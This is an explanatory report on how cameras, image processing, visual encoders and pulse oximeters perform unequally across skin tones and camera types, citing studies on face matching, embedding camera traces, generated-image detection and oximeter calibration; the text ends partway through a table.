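*Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) measured the average brightness of facial skin in 127,319 pictures from MORPH, a collection of police mugshots with consistent indoor lighting and a mid-grey background. On a scale from 0 to 255, it was 139 for Black men, 144 for Black women, 188 for white men and 191 for white women. A gap in this direction can arise without a faulty meter, since the camera in the worked example meters correctly on a grey card and still puts the two faces at 160 and 80.

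Wu and colleagues then counted false matches, using a threshold that gave about one per 10,000 comparisons of white men. For white men, the rate rose from 9.6 per 100,000 at middling brightness to 25.5 when both pictures were strongly over-exposed. For Black women, it rose from 327 at middling brightness to 487 when both were under-exposed. The likely reason is that very dark and very bright faces contain less variation, so different people look more alike. On average, skin pixels deviated from their mean by about 35 levels at middling brightness and about 25 at either extreme. Accuracy was best when facial brightness was between 160 and 205, a range that contained 62 per cent of the pictures of white men but 24 per cent of those of Black men.

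Brightness explains only part of the gap. Even at middling brightness, Black women had 34 times as many false matches as white men with the matcher ArcFace, and 2.7 times as many with a commercial matcher on the same pictures. A difference that large between matchers points to the software or its training data. The study also measured brightness in finished pictures, where it depends on skin, lighting, exposure and processing together, so it doesn't isolate the camera's contribution.

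Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, held the matcher fixed and changed which MORPH pictures they compared. They studied pairs of pictures of the same woman. In the full collection, Black women's pairs had higher similarity scores than white women's, which put white women at a disadvantage. The gap, measured as d′ (the distance between the two groups' average scores relative to the spread of the scores), was about 0.52. When the researchers selected 1,000 pairs from each group in which the two pictures had almost the same brightness, the gap fell by 47 per cent, to 0.28.

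Another selection left out pictures whose skin brightness had a single peak, often a sign of over-exposure in pictures of white women, and the gap fell by 40 per cent. Average scores rose for both groups. The training set was the same throughout, so it can't account for the change. But the researchers selected from existing pairs and took no new pictures, so pairs with matching brightness may also resemble each other in other ways, such as pose or the date of the photographs.

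The clearest evidence on how cameras and software interact comes from face detection. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, tested two photo kiosks for travellers on 624 volunteers, whose skin they measured with a colorimeter. One kiosk failed to acquire a usable picture of 2 people and the other of 44. To find out why, the researchers ran three freely available face detectors on pictures from the better kiosk and on carefully posed enrolment photographs of the same people:

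| Detector | Faces missed in enrolment photographs | Faces missed in kiosk pictures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV (an older method) | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib (an older method) | 0% | 4.02% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |

After controlling for hats and glasses, the OpenCV detector, which the worse kiosk also used, missed an estimated 0.28 per cent of faces in kiosk pictures for the lightest skin in the sample and 24.34 per cent for the darkest. The neural network found every face in the same pictures, so the camera had recorded enough information to locate them. Better pictures also nearly eliminated the OpenCV detector's failures. Since either better software or better pictures would have worked, it is misleading to blame only the camera or only the software.

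This comparison also has limits. The enrolment staff asked people to remove hats and glasses and placed them in front of a grey background, so more than the camera changed. The three detectors differ in design as well as training data. None of these experiments varied the camera and the make-up of the training set independently, so nobody can say how much of a gap is due to each.

### Real Tone and other changes to the camera

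There is less direct evidence about whom camera makers had in mind when they chose their defaults. McDuff (2021), in *Camera Measurement of Physiological Vital Signs*, writes that makers have often optimised cameras for affluent Western and Asian customers, but cites an article about colour film for this. McDuff also plots the brightness of faces in photographs from several countries. The values cluster near the middle of the range for Britain, Germany and Australia, and near zero for Mali and Nigeria. Darker skin would produce some of that difference with any camera. McDuff adds that little work has tried to address performance gaps caused by hardware.

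Google acknowledged a problem with its own cameras and in 2021 began to ship changes under the name Real Tone, which it describes as an approach to tuning and "not a single technology". The changes affect several of the steps above. Automatic exposure is meant to avoid making people of colour look unnaturally dark or bright, another algorithm reduces the haze that stray light causes, and the phone sharpens pictures taken in low light, where Google says darker skin can come out blurrier. A Google manager quoted in No Film School's *Though Incredibly Capable, Smartphone Cameras Still Struggle With Darker Skin Tones* said that the company had added more than 10,000 images in a year to the data it uses to tune the camera. In effect, Google widened its reference standard, much as Kodak did when it added women of other races to its cards, but Google's new reference changed the camera itself.

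Independent evidence is limited. The Washington Post compared Google's Pixel 7 Pro with phones from Apple and Samsung, and No Film School reports that all three had improved somewhat but still had trouble with darker skin. Comparing finished pictures can show whether people look right, but not which processing step made the difference. Neither Google's descriptions nor this comparison includes a test of a trained model. More shading in dark skin should help a matcher, as in the worked example. But a faithful portrait of a dark face may fall below the range of 160 to 205 in which Wu and colleagues found the best accuracy, so a camera tuned for portraits isn't necessarily the best for recognition.

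### Processing tuned for a detector

Engineers can also tune the ISP for a model instead of a human viewer. *AdaptiveISP* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this for object detection. It starts from a nearly unprocessed picture and has ten operations available, including white balance, tone mapping, denoising and sharpening. A small neural network chooses one operation and its strength, then chooses the next based on the result, for up to five steps. The researchers trained the network by rewarding each operation that reduced the errors of YOLOv3, an object detector they left unchanged.

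AdaptiveISP was trained on 1,830 pairs of pictures from a low-light collection and tested on another 400. The score was mean average precision, which counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one enough. YOLOv3 scored 55.6 on pictures from the existing processing, 70.1 with a fixed ISP tuned for detection, and 71.4 with AdaptiveISP. Most of the gain therefore came from tuning the processing for the detector, and choosing different steps for each picture added only 1.3 points. Two other detectors not used in training also improved, from 57.0 to 69.7 and from 50.3 to 74.0. On a small set of street scenes taken with a phone, however, another tuned ISP scored 70.9 against AdaptiveISP's 70.1.

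The system chose different operations from those in an ordinary camera. When the researchers tuned it only for accuracy, it never denoised the picture, always sharpened or blurred it, and always removed some of its colour. The pictures were dark and noisy, so colour may have hindered more than it helped. The same settings would be unsuitable for a task that depends on colour, such as judging a rash.

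Skipping the ISP also has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues point out that raw formats vary between cameras, so a detector trained on raw files may need retraining for each sensor. They also cite work in which such detectors did worse than detectors given processed images.

An ISP tuned this way still has a reference standard, now the detector's score on a particular collection of pictures. Wang and colleagues used everyday objects and did not test skin tones. If someone tuned an ISP for face detection on a collection with few dark-skinned faces, the average score could rise while those faces became harder to detect. Tuning for a detector removes the assumption that a person will look at the picture, but someone still has to choose which scenes and people count as typical.

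## Camera traces in general-purpose image models

An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, which usually has a few hundred to about two thousand entries. Ideally, two pictures of the same dog would have similar embeddings whichever camera took them, but embeddings also vary with the camera and with how software compressed the file, even when people can't see a difference. Two linked studies by researchers in Osaka and Prague measured this effect and looked for its source in the training data.

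### Reading the camera from an embedding

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 publicly available encoders. Eleven are supervised encoders trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labeled by category, such as dog breed or kind of vehicle. Twenty-four are vision-language encoders, which learned to match pictures with their captions; the best known is OpenAI's CLIP. The other twelve are self-supervised encoders, such as Meta's DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels or captions.

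The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings. This classifier only multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight and adds up the results, so it can't do much analysis of its own. If it predicts a camera setting better than chance, the embeddings must contain information about that setting.

They began with changes that software makes after the photograph is taken. They re-saved each ImageNet picture with one of six JPEG settings, combining three quality levels (75, 85 and 95) with full or reduced colour resolution. They chose the setting at random, so it was unrelated to the subject of the picture. With the best vision-language encoders, the classifier identified the setting more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. It also exceeded 80 per cent in identifying three degrees of sharpening and three of resizing,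 where guessing gives 33.3 per cent. Self-supervised encoders generally gave the lowest accuracy.

Camera settings are harder to test because photographers choose them to suit the subject. A blog post about the study, also called *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, gives the example of night photographs. These often need a high ISO, so a classifier could "predict" the ISO just by recognising that it was night. To reduce this problem, Ramos and colleagues collected FlickrExif, a set of 356,459 photographs from Flickr that still had their acquisition metadata. They took no more than ten pictures per photographer per month, and no photographer appeared in both the training and the test set. They also blanked out the central 95 per cent of every picture, leaving too little for the encoders to recognise ImageNet's categories.

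Even from these edges, the classifier could often identify the camera's manufacturer. With nine manufacturers, random guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time. Accuracy was above 20 per cent with every vision-language encoder and above 30 with some. It was below 20 with some supervised encoders, and no self-supervised encoder passed 30. The edges can still show whether a scene was dark or bright, so the photo's subject may have had some influence. Accuracy was higher without the masking, so a visible subject clearly helps.

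These results come from a revised version of the study. In the original version, according to the blog post, self-supervised encoders predicted camera settings with close to chance accuracy. For the revision, the researchers masked the images after cropping and used the same crop for every encoder. The differences between the three types of encoder narrowed, and the self-supervised ones were the most accurate for some settings. Self-supervised encoders therefore hold information about the camera, although it interferes less with their other uses.

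### When the camera outweighs the subject

Camera information in an embedding is harmless if later steps ignore it, but an image search can't easily do that because it ranks pictures by the similarity of their whole embeddings. In an invented example, a picture of the same scene as the query, taken with a different type of camera, has a similarity of 0.90. A picture of a slightly different scene, taken with the same type of camera as the query, would have a similarity of 0.88 without the camera's effect. If the shared camera type adds 0.03, the wrong picture scores 0.91 and ranks first.

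Ramos and colleagues built PairCams, a set of 730 scenes photographed twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Both cameras used automatic exposure and white balance. Given one photo as a query, each encoder had to rank the other photo of the same scene, its twin, first. In the easier test, the wrong answers came from the other type of camera, like the twin. In the harder test, they came from the same type as the query. All 47 encoders did worse in the harder test, and the vision-language encoders lost the most. An encoder that found the twin almost every time in the easier test could find it less than 85% of the time in the harder one.

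Most of the digital cameras dated from 2004 to 2014, and most of the phones from 2018 or later. Two current phones might differ from each other much less. The researchers also chose the wrong answers to make the camera type as misleading as possible, whereas an ordinary collection would mix both types.

A classification test gave a similar result. A simple classifier chose a category for each test picture from the labels of the ten most similar labelled pictures. The researchers re-saved the labelled pictures so that either those in the correct category or those in all the wrong categories shared the test picture's JPEG setting. Accuracy differed greatly between the two arrangements, especially with vision-language encoders. But this required a separate labelled set for every test picture. When the researchers assigned the settings at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than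 when every picture had the same setting.

Such arrangements could arise by accident, for example if a museum photographed its coins with one camera and its medals with another. Ramos and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but they found that camera type affects similarity in ordinary Flickr photographs. With one version of CLIP, 70 per cent of a picture's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, compared with 54 per cent for DINOv2. Some of this may be due to subject matter, since people photograph different things with phones and dedicated cameras.

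### Shortcuts in the training data

Ramos and colleagues couldn't identify the cause, partly because many encoders were trained on private data. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested a possible explanation. If photographers use certain settings for certain subjects, traces of those settings help to predict the correct label or caption, so an encoder could learn to use them as a shortcut.

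To measure how closely settings and subjects go together, the researchers used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible). It is

V = √( χ² / (n × (k − 1)) )

where *n* is the number of pictures and *k* is the number of subjects or the number of settings, whichever is smaller. To get χ², one takes every combination of subject and setting, squares the difference between the actual count and the count expected without any association, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results.

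Suppose a collection has 100 bird pictures and 100 kitchen pictures. Of the bird pictures, 60 have high JPEG quality and 40 have low, while 40 of the kitchen pictures have high quality and 60 have low. If subject and JPEG quality were unrelated, each of the four counts would be 50. Each actual count differs from 50 by 10, so χ² is 4 × 10²/50 = 8, and V is √(8/200) = 0.2.

V between JPEG settings and subjects was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and 0.067 in the larger version, which has about 21,000. Encoders trained on the larger version held more information about processing and cameras, and that information interfered more with object recognition. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence, since the two versions also differ in size and variety. Both values are also low. With 1,000 categories and 1.3 million pictures, chance alone would give a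 V of about 0.03 unless the calculation corrects for it.

Stojnić and colleagues therefore created associations of known strength. They defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one at random to each of the 1,000 categories. Each picture received its category's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise. V is roughly equal to *p*, and when *p* is 0 the setting is unrelated to the subject. Each setting belongs to about 45 categories, so when *p* is 1, a network that recognises only the compression can narrow the choice from 1,000 categories to about 45.

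They trained a new copy of ResNet50, a widely used image network, on each version. When *p* was 0, JPEG settings could be identified from the embeddings with accuracy close to chance. As *p* rose, they became easier to identify. Resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the aperture also became easier to identify, although the researchers had manipulated only the compression. The networks had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel detail in general. When *p* was 1, the embeddings of two sample categories were almost completely mixed together and grouped by compression instead of by category.

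Accuracy on ImageNet's original test set barely changed with weak associations and dropped with strong ones. But accuracy rose on test pictures that the researchers had compressed by the same rule as the training pictures. A developer who tested only on pictures from the same source would have mistaken the shortcut for an improvement.

ResNet50 processes a picture in five blocks, one after another. In every version the researchers examined, the JPEG setting was easy to identify after the second block, since early blocks respond to fine detail. This information weakened in the later blocks of the ordinary network but strengthened in those of a network trained with a strong association. The researchers found the same general pattern when they used resizing instead of compression, and in two networks of a different design. These experiments show that associations in the training data can cause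 the sensitivity. But the strongest associations tested were many times stronger than those in ImageNet, where the harm to ordinary accuracy is probably small.

The other large source of training pictures is the web. Re-LAION-2B contains roughly two billion captioned web pictures, about 40 million of which still have acquisition metadata. Stojnić and colleagues used software to sort the captions into 6,238 topics. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because the photographers stood further away. Bird and kitchen pictures differed in exposure time.

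They made three training sets from these pictures, each with 6.4 million. The first was a random sample, with a V of 0.255 between topics and combinations of manufacturer, aperture, exposure time and ISO. In the second, they strengthened the association to 0.396 by keeping only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings. In the third, they weakened it to 0.166 by evening out the topics within each combination. They then trained networks on each set in the same way as CLIP.

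Camera type interfered most with the PairCams search results of networks trained on the set with a V of 0.396, and these networks were also the worst at recognising objects. Networks trained on the set with a V of 0.166 were the best at recognising objects and usually showed the least interference. However, the linear test showed no clear trend in how much camera information the embeddings held. Keeping only 40 topics per combination also reduces the variety of pictures, which alone could have lowered accuracy.

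Pictures with metadata may not be typical of the web. In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) examined 13 common image collections, including an earlier LAION collection of about 414 million pictures. They could download about 304 million of these, of which only 5.8 million (1.9 per cent) recorded shutter speed, aperture and ISO. They also found that photographers had used automatic settings for 50 to 80 per cent of pictures, so camera makers' defaults determine the exposure of much of the data that general-purpose models learn from.

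### Removing the traces

Self-supervised training gives models less opportunity to learn this kind of shortcut. DINOv2 learns to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same picture, so there are no labels or captions that a camera trace could help predict. The alterations include random colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale, which also damage the traces. The model still has some sensitivity to them, probably because both versions come from the same camera and a shared trace helps to match them.

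Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style encoder on about 15 million Flickr pictures, with and without these alterations. With them, the linear classifier became much worse at identifying JPEG compression and other processing. Its accuracy on camera settings also fell, but less sharply and less consistently. The alterations can't be the whole explanation, because Google's SigLIP encoders were trained without strong alterations and still hold less information about JPEG settings than some similar encoders.

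Stojnić and colleagues then tried two remedies on networks with no artificial association. In the first, they trained ResNet50 on ImageNet with colour jitter (random changes of colour), blur and greyscale conversion added to the usual alterations. Blur alone reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to the camera. Using all three reduced both.

The second remedy works on a finished encoder. The researchers added a linear layer, which converts each embedding into a new one of the same length, and trained it against a classifier. First the classifier learned to identify JPEG settings from the new embeddings. Then the researchers froze the classifier and adjusted the layer to minimise

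loss = 40 × A + 20 × B + C

*A* is large if the new embedding is far from the original, *B* is large if pictures with the same JPEG setting have similar embeddings, and *C* is large if the classifier favours some settings over others. They repeated the two steps ten times. Although the layer learned only from JPEG settings, it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras.

The table gives the results for ResNet50. The last two columns show how much accuracy depends on whether the correct or the wrong pictures share the query's JPEG setting or camera type, so lower is better.

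| Remedy | JPEG setting identified (guessing: 16.7%) | Manufacturer identified (guessing: 11.1%) | Objects recognised | Effect of JPEG setting (points) | Effect of camera type (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Extra alterations | 30.7% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Linear layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 1.6 |

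Together, the two remedies removed most of the interference from compression and about half of the interference from camera type, but lowered object recognition by 1.7 points. The embeddings still held some information about both. When the researchers added the linear layer to CLIP, DINOv2 and other released encoders, object recognition stayed the same or improved slightly.

If an encoder relies on shortcuts, removing them should help most with pictures unlike its training data. With the extra alterations, ResNet50's accuracy rose from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, and from 34.5 to 37.7 on ImageNet-R, a set of art and other renditions of objects. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, it rose only from 44.2 to 45.0. The gains on drawings may have little to do with cameras, since training on grey pictures should itself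 improve accuracy on pencil sketches.

The linear layer is a somewhat better test, because its training involved only JPEG settings. It improved results most for the encoders that were most sensitive to begin with, which were the vision-language encoders and the supervised ConvNeXt. For less sensitive encoders such as DINOv2, it sometimes lowered accuracy on the unusual pictures, so it makes sense to measure an encoder's sensitivity before applying the layer.

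Neither study tested for harm to particular groups. If people in one region mostly use older phones, an encoder sensitive to camera traces might perform worse on their pictures. But both studies measured average performance on objects and scenes, so their results can't show whether this happens or whether the remedies would help.

### Detecting generated images

Sensitivity to fine pixel detail can also help detect AI-generated pictures. Earlier research had found that CLIP embeddings distinguish them well from photographs, and Ramos and colleagues suspected that this ability and the camera traces had the same underlying cause. Stojnić and colleagues tested this with their ResNet50 networks, classing each picture as real or generated according to the most similar example in a reference set. The ordinary network was right 57.3 per cent of the time on average, where guessing gives 50. Networks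 trained with strong JPEG associations did better overall, but their accuracy on pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E hardly changed (57.4 against 57.5 per cent for the strongest association). All of these networks are weak detectors, so the result supports only a partial explanation.

Results from stronger detectors suggest that they rely on other cues. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) trained linear classifiers on embeddings, using fakes from one generator, and tested them on ten generators. They scored each detector by how reliably it ranks fakes above real pictures, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The largest version of DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, averaged 98.8. Among the vision-language encoders, MetaCLIP 2 averaged 96.9 and OpenCLIP 84.9. If sensitivity to camera traces were the main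 requirement, a self-supervised encoder should not come first. But size also matters, since the smaller versions of DINOv3 scored below MetaCLIP 2.

To find out what the detectors relied on, Cozzolino and colleagues passed real photographs through an image generator that reproduced them almost exactly. They then combined the coarse structure of each photograph with the fine detail of its copy, and vice versa. The detectors' scores depended mostly on which image supplied the coarse structure. JPEG compression mainly affects fine detail, and even quite strong compression had little effect on the DINOv3 detector's accuracy. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) also attributes DINOv3's success to coarse structure across the whole picture.

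Other methods do seem to depend on fine detail. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector that needs no training on fakes and relies on how embeddings respond to small disturbances. The detector worked much better with CLIP than with DINOv2 or a small version of DINOv3, plausibly because self-supervised training makes encoders insensitive to small local changes. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that detectors now generally get better results with DINOv2 and DINOv3. Sensitivity to camera traces therefore helps some detectors, but the best ones no longer need much of it.

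Some researchers use camera information deliberately. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) trains a detector using the metadata of photographs. Such details can also become a shortcut. In *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025), the real pictures used to train one detector had undergone extra JPEG compression, and the detector came to judge pictures entirely by signs of compression.

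Generated pictures may also carry camera traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on pictures of ImageNet's categories that Stable Diffusion had generated. All the pictures were saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings, so compression couldn't reveal their subject. A linear classifier still identified JPEG settings from the networks' embeddings with 29.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 37.3 per cent for networks trained on real photographs. For resizing, the figures were 61.6 and 63.4 per cent.

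The researchers suggest that Stable Diffusion imitates the traces that accompanied each subject in its training pictures. If so, replacing photographs with generated pictures wouldn't remove the shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that a network trained on only one JPEG setting never has to learn to ignore the others. Compressing each generated picture at a randomly chosen JPEG setting would help separate the two explanations.

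### Tests of current multimodal models

Multimodal models, which give text answers to questions about pictures, usually contain an image encoder. Ramos and Stojnić both tested encoders with public weights. The companies behind the leading commercial models don't publish their encoders, so outsiders can't run the linear test on them and have to rely on the models' answers.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested 13 open models on photographs taken with different camera settings. They photographed 100 simple scenes, each containing two to five objects of one kind, in a dark room with controlled lamps. By varying shutter speed, aperture and ISO, they made 37,558 pictures. Many of these looked nearly the same because, for example, halving the exposure time and doubling the ISO leaves the brightness unchanged. They then asked the models what the objects were and how many there were.

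All the models sometimes changed their answers between pictures that looked nearly the same. For DeepSeek-VL-7B, one of the best, the spread in accuracy on some questions exceeded the average accuracy in 10 to 20 per cent of the groups of similar pictures. Different camera settings also change noise and depth of field, so not every changed answer was a reaction to an invisible trace.

Compression causes errors too. *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (2025) tested vision-language models on more than a million compressed images. A small added component improved performance by 10 to 30 per cent, but it couldn't restore information that compression had removed.

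Models can be sensitive to a camera setting without being able to name it. *CameraBench* (Fang and Chen, 2025) tested whether several models could choose between two possible sets of camera settings for a photograph. When only one setting differed, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 scored close to chance. The test used only 100 photographs, and both models are now old.

*MediaStormBench-CameraLog* (Mai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a related task. Professional video cameras often store brightness on a logarithmic curve that differs between manufacturers, and editors need to know the curve to restore the colours. Each model received three frames from each of 330 clips and had to choose the right curve from a list. The best models were right 20 per cent of the time. Always choosing the most common curve would have scored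 16 per cent, and seven models did worse.

Many of the correct answers seem to have been guesses based on what the footage showed. The models often recognised footage from the drone maker DJI, probably because it showed aerial views. When Mai and colleagues removed the correct curve from the list, nine of the models almost never replied that they couldn't tell. The researchers also converted the same frames to 11 different curves, and the models mostly gave the same answer for every version.

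A known reference in the picture helped some models. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on artificial frames containing a grey card and colour patches rose from 39 to as much as 82 per cent once it had the manufacturers' formulas. On artificial frames of ordinary scenes, it rose only from 3 to 17 per cent at best. A simple program using the same formulas reached 71 per cent on those scenes, partly because the researchers had given every scene the average brightness that the program assumed. The program reached only 9 per cent on the real clips, so the task is difficult for programs as well.

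These results don't contradict those of Ramos and colleagues, who trained a classifier to find camera information in embeddings. A multimodal model's encoder may hold similar information that the rest of the model can't express in text. Mai and colleagues also didn't test whether changing the curve alters a model's description of the scene, which would be more comparable to the errors in the PairCams search.

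## Pulse oximeters and skin pigment

A pulse oximeter's errors are easier to measure than a camera's, because a laboratory can check the oximeter's reading against a blood sample, whereas a photograph of a face has no single correct brightness. The oximeter, usually a clip worn on a fingertip, estimates the percentage of hemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. Doctors write this estimate as SpO2 and the laboratory's measurement of the same percentage as SaO2. At the same SaO2, many oximeters give higher readings on dark skin than on light skin. The average difference is often only one or two percentage points, and researchers disagree about how much it matters.

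### From two lights to a percentage

Takuo Aoyagi, an engineer at the Japanese company Nihon Kohden, presented the method in 1974, according to *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* (Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann, 2024). The clip shines red light (about 660 nanometres) and infrared light (about 940) through the finger, and a sensor measures how much gets through. Hemoglobin absorbs less red light and more infrared when it carries oxygen. Skin, bone and the blood in the veins also absorb a lot of light, but the amount hardly changes from one second to the next. Each heartbeat pushes a little more arterial blood into the finger, so both signals dip in time with the pulse, and the depth of the dips depends mainly on the arterial blood.

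For each colour, the device divides the size of the dip by the average signal. It then divides the red result by the infrared one. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, write this ratio as

R = (ΔT_red / T_red) / (ΔT_IR / T_IR)

where ΔT is the change in transmitted light over a heartbeat and T is the average. If the red signal dips by 1 per cent and the infrared by 2 per cent, R is 0.5. As the blood loses oxygen, the red dip deepens and R rises.

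A stored formula then converts R into a percentage. A common textbook version is

SpO2 = 110 − 25R

so an R of 0.5 gives 97.5 per cent and an R of 1 gives 85. Engineers can't work out the two constants from optics alone, because they would need to know how far each colour travels as it scatters through a finger. Instead, manufacturers recruit healthy volunteers, lower the oxygen in the gas they breathe, and take arterial blood samples while recording R. They fit the constants to these pairs of values. The fitted curve is the oximeter's calibration default, and the volunteers' blood is the reference standard.

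About 85 per cent of the volunteers usually have light skin, according to Benner and colleagues. Suppose that dark skin raises readings by 1.5 points at every saturation. A curve fitted to have zero average error across such a group would read about 0.2 points too low on light skin and 1.3 points too high on dark skin. With equal numbers of each, it would read 0.75 points too low on light skin and 0.75 points too high on dark skin. Changing the mix of volunteers can change which group gets the larger error, but one curve can't be right for both.

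### How pigment changes the ratio

Dividing each dip by the average signal removes the effect of skin colour exactly only for light of a single wavelength. If melanin, the main skin pigment, absorbs half of that light, it halves both the dip and the average, so their ratio stays the same. But the light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in ordinary oximeters each emit a band of wavelengths, typically 20 to 50 nanometres wide, and melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the band more than the longer ones. The red light that gets through dark skin has a slightly longer average wavelength. At longer red wavelengths, blood with and without oxygen absorbs light more similarly, so the red dip becomes shallower, which lowers R and raises the SpO2 reading. In the textbook formula, a drop in R from 0.92 to 0.86 raises the reading from 87 to 88.5 per cent.

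In *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, Blaney and Fantini (2026) tested this explanation in a computer model of light passing through tissue. The correct conversion curve depended on the amount of melanin when the light came from LEDs but not when it came from lasers, which they modelled as emitting a single wavelength. However, they cite an earlier simulation that produced a similar effect without a broad band of wavelengths, so there may be more than one cause.

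In *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025) separated pigment from most other differences between patients by using Hampshire pigs, which have both dark and pale patches of skin. They attached identical sensors to neighbouring patches and gradually lowered the animals' oxygen saturation from 100 to about 70 per cent, taking around ten arterial blood samples each time. Both sensors measured the same animal's blood at the same moment, so differences in illness or treatment could not explain a gap between their readings.

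As the oxygen fell, R rose less in dark skin than in pale skin. The researchers traced this to the red signal, since the infrared signal responded in much the same way on both patches. Suppose that saturation falls from 97.5 to 85 per cent. In pale skin R rises from 0.5 to 1, as the formula assumes, but in dark skin it rises only to 0.9. The device then shows 87.5 per cent on dark skin, 2.5 points too high, although its initial reading was correct.

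The final analysis covered six trials on two pigs, and trials on the same animal aren't fully independent. The sensors measured reflected light, whereas most fingertip clips measure light that passes through the finger. The researchers used the same LED brightness on both patches, so a weaker signal from dark skin could have affected the results, although they excluded poor recordings. The experiment is good evidence that pigment can change R, but it can't provide a correction for human patients.

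An oximeter that always reads 1.5 points too high still shows a fall from 97 to 93 per cent as 4 points, but one that responds too weakly to falling oxygen shows a smaller fall. This matters in sleep apnea, where breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep and doctors often count only events in which saturation falls by a set amount. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that scoring based on oxygen identified about 20 per cent fewer of the events seen in airflow recordings in Black participants than in white ones. The pig experiment suggests one possible reason, but the sleep study compared different people, whose oxygen may also fall by different amounts when they stop breathing.

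### Comparisons with arterial blood

The problem became widely known in December 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues published an analysis of hospital records from two cohorts of seriously ill adults. They looked for occult hypoxemia, defined as an SaO2 below 88 per cent while the oximeter showed 92 to 96 per cent. Feldman and Lane-Fall's *APSF Statement on Pulse Oximetry and Skin Tone* (2021), written for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, gives its frequency as 11.7 per cent for Black patients and 3.6 per cent for white patients. The frequency was about three times as high for Black patients in both cohorts.

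*Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation* (Singh, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) combined 23 studies containing a total of 197,353 pairs of oximeter readings and blood samples. On average, oximeters read 0.70 points too high on light skin, 0.27 on medium skin and 1.27 on dark skin. The difference between light and dark skin was statistically significant, but the researchers, some of whom work for the health technology company Verily, concluded that the overestimation may not be clinically relevant. They counted an average error as relevant only if it exceeded 4 points in either direction.

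Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, designed a study to avoid several weaknesses of hospital records. They tested five inexpensive fingertip models that England's National Health Service (NHS) had given to people with covid-19 to use at home. The participants were 903 patients on ventilators in 24 intensive care units. Staff put two of the oximeters on the patient's hand just before taking a routine arterial blood sample, which gave 11,018 pairs of readings. They also measured the individual typology angle of the skin on the back of the hand with an instrument.

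All five oximeter models read too high when SaO2 was low and too low when it was high. At a given SaO2, average readings were 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for a typical patient with dark skin (an angle of −44°) than for one with light skin (46°). This upward shift worsened the overestimates at low SaO2 but brought readings at high SaO2 closer to the true value.

These small shifts led to large differences in missed cases. The home scheme advised people to seek medical help if their reading was 94 or lower. Among patients whose SaO2 was 92 or lower, the share of readings above 94 ranged across oximeter models from 1.2 to 26.9 per cent for light skin and from 7.6 to 62.2 per cent for dark skin. False alarms were less common for darker skin.

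Doctors could in principle compensate for a constant offset by using a higher alarm level for patients with dark skin. Feldman and Lane-Fall mention a 1990 study that recommended a target of 95 per cent for these patients, compared with 92 for white patients. However, Martin and colleagues found that readings also tended to be worse at distinguishing low from adequate saturation on darker skin, whatever the alarm level, so a higher level would catch more cases but also cause more false alarms.

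The patients in this study were much sicker than the home users the NHS bought the devices for. Many may have had poor circulation in their fingers, which can increase the effect of pigment. Only 95 of 5,656 blood samples had a saturation below 88 per cent, so the estimates of occult hypoxemia are imprecise.

### How the accuracy figure hides an offset

Regulators judge oximeters mainly by the root mean square error, or A_rms, which combines the average error with random scatter:

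A_rms = √(bias² + scatter²)

For the usual finger clips, US guidance limits root-mean-square error to 3 per cent. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 87 per cent, the alarm sounds below 92, and readings are normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the oximeter has no bias, only readings at least 5 points (two standard deviations) too high trigger no alarm, which happens 2.3 per cent of the time. If it reads 1.5 points too high on average, a random error of 3.5 points is enough, and 8.1 per cent of readings trigger no alarm.

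| Bias (points) | Scatter (points) | A_rms | Readings of 92 or more at a true saturation of 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
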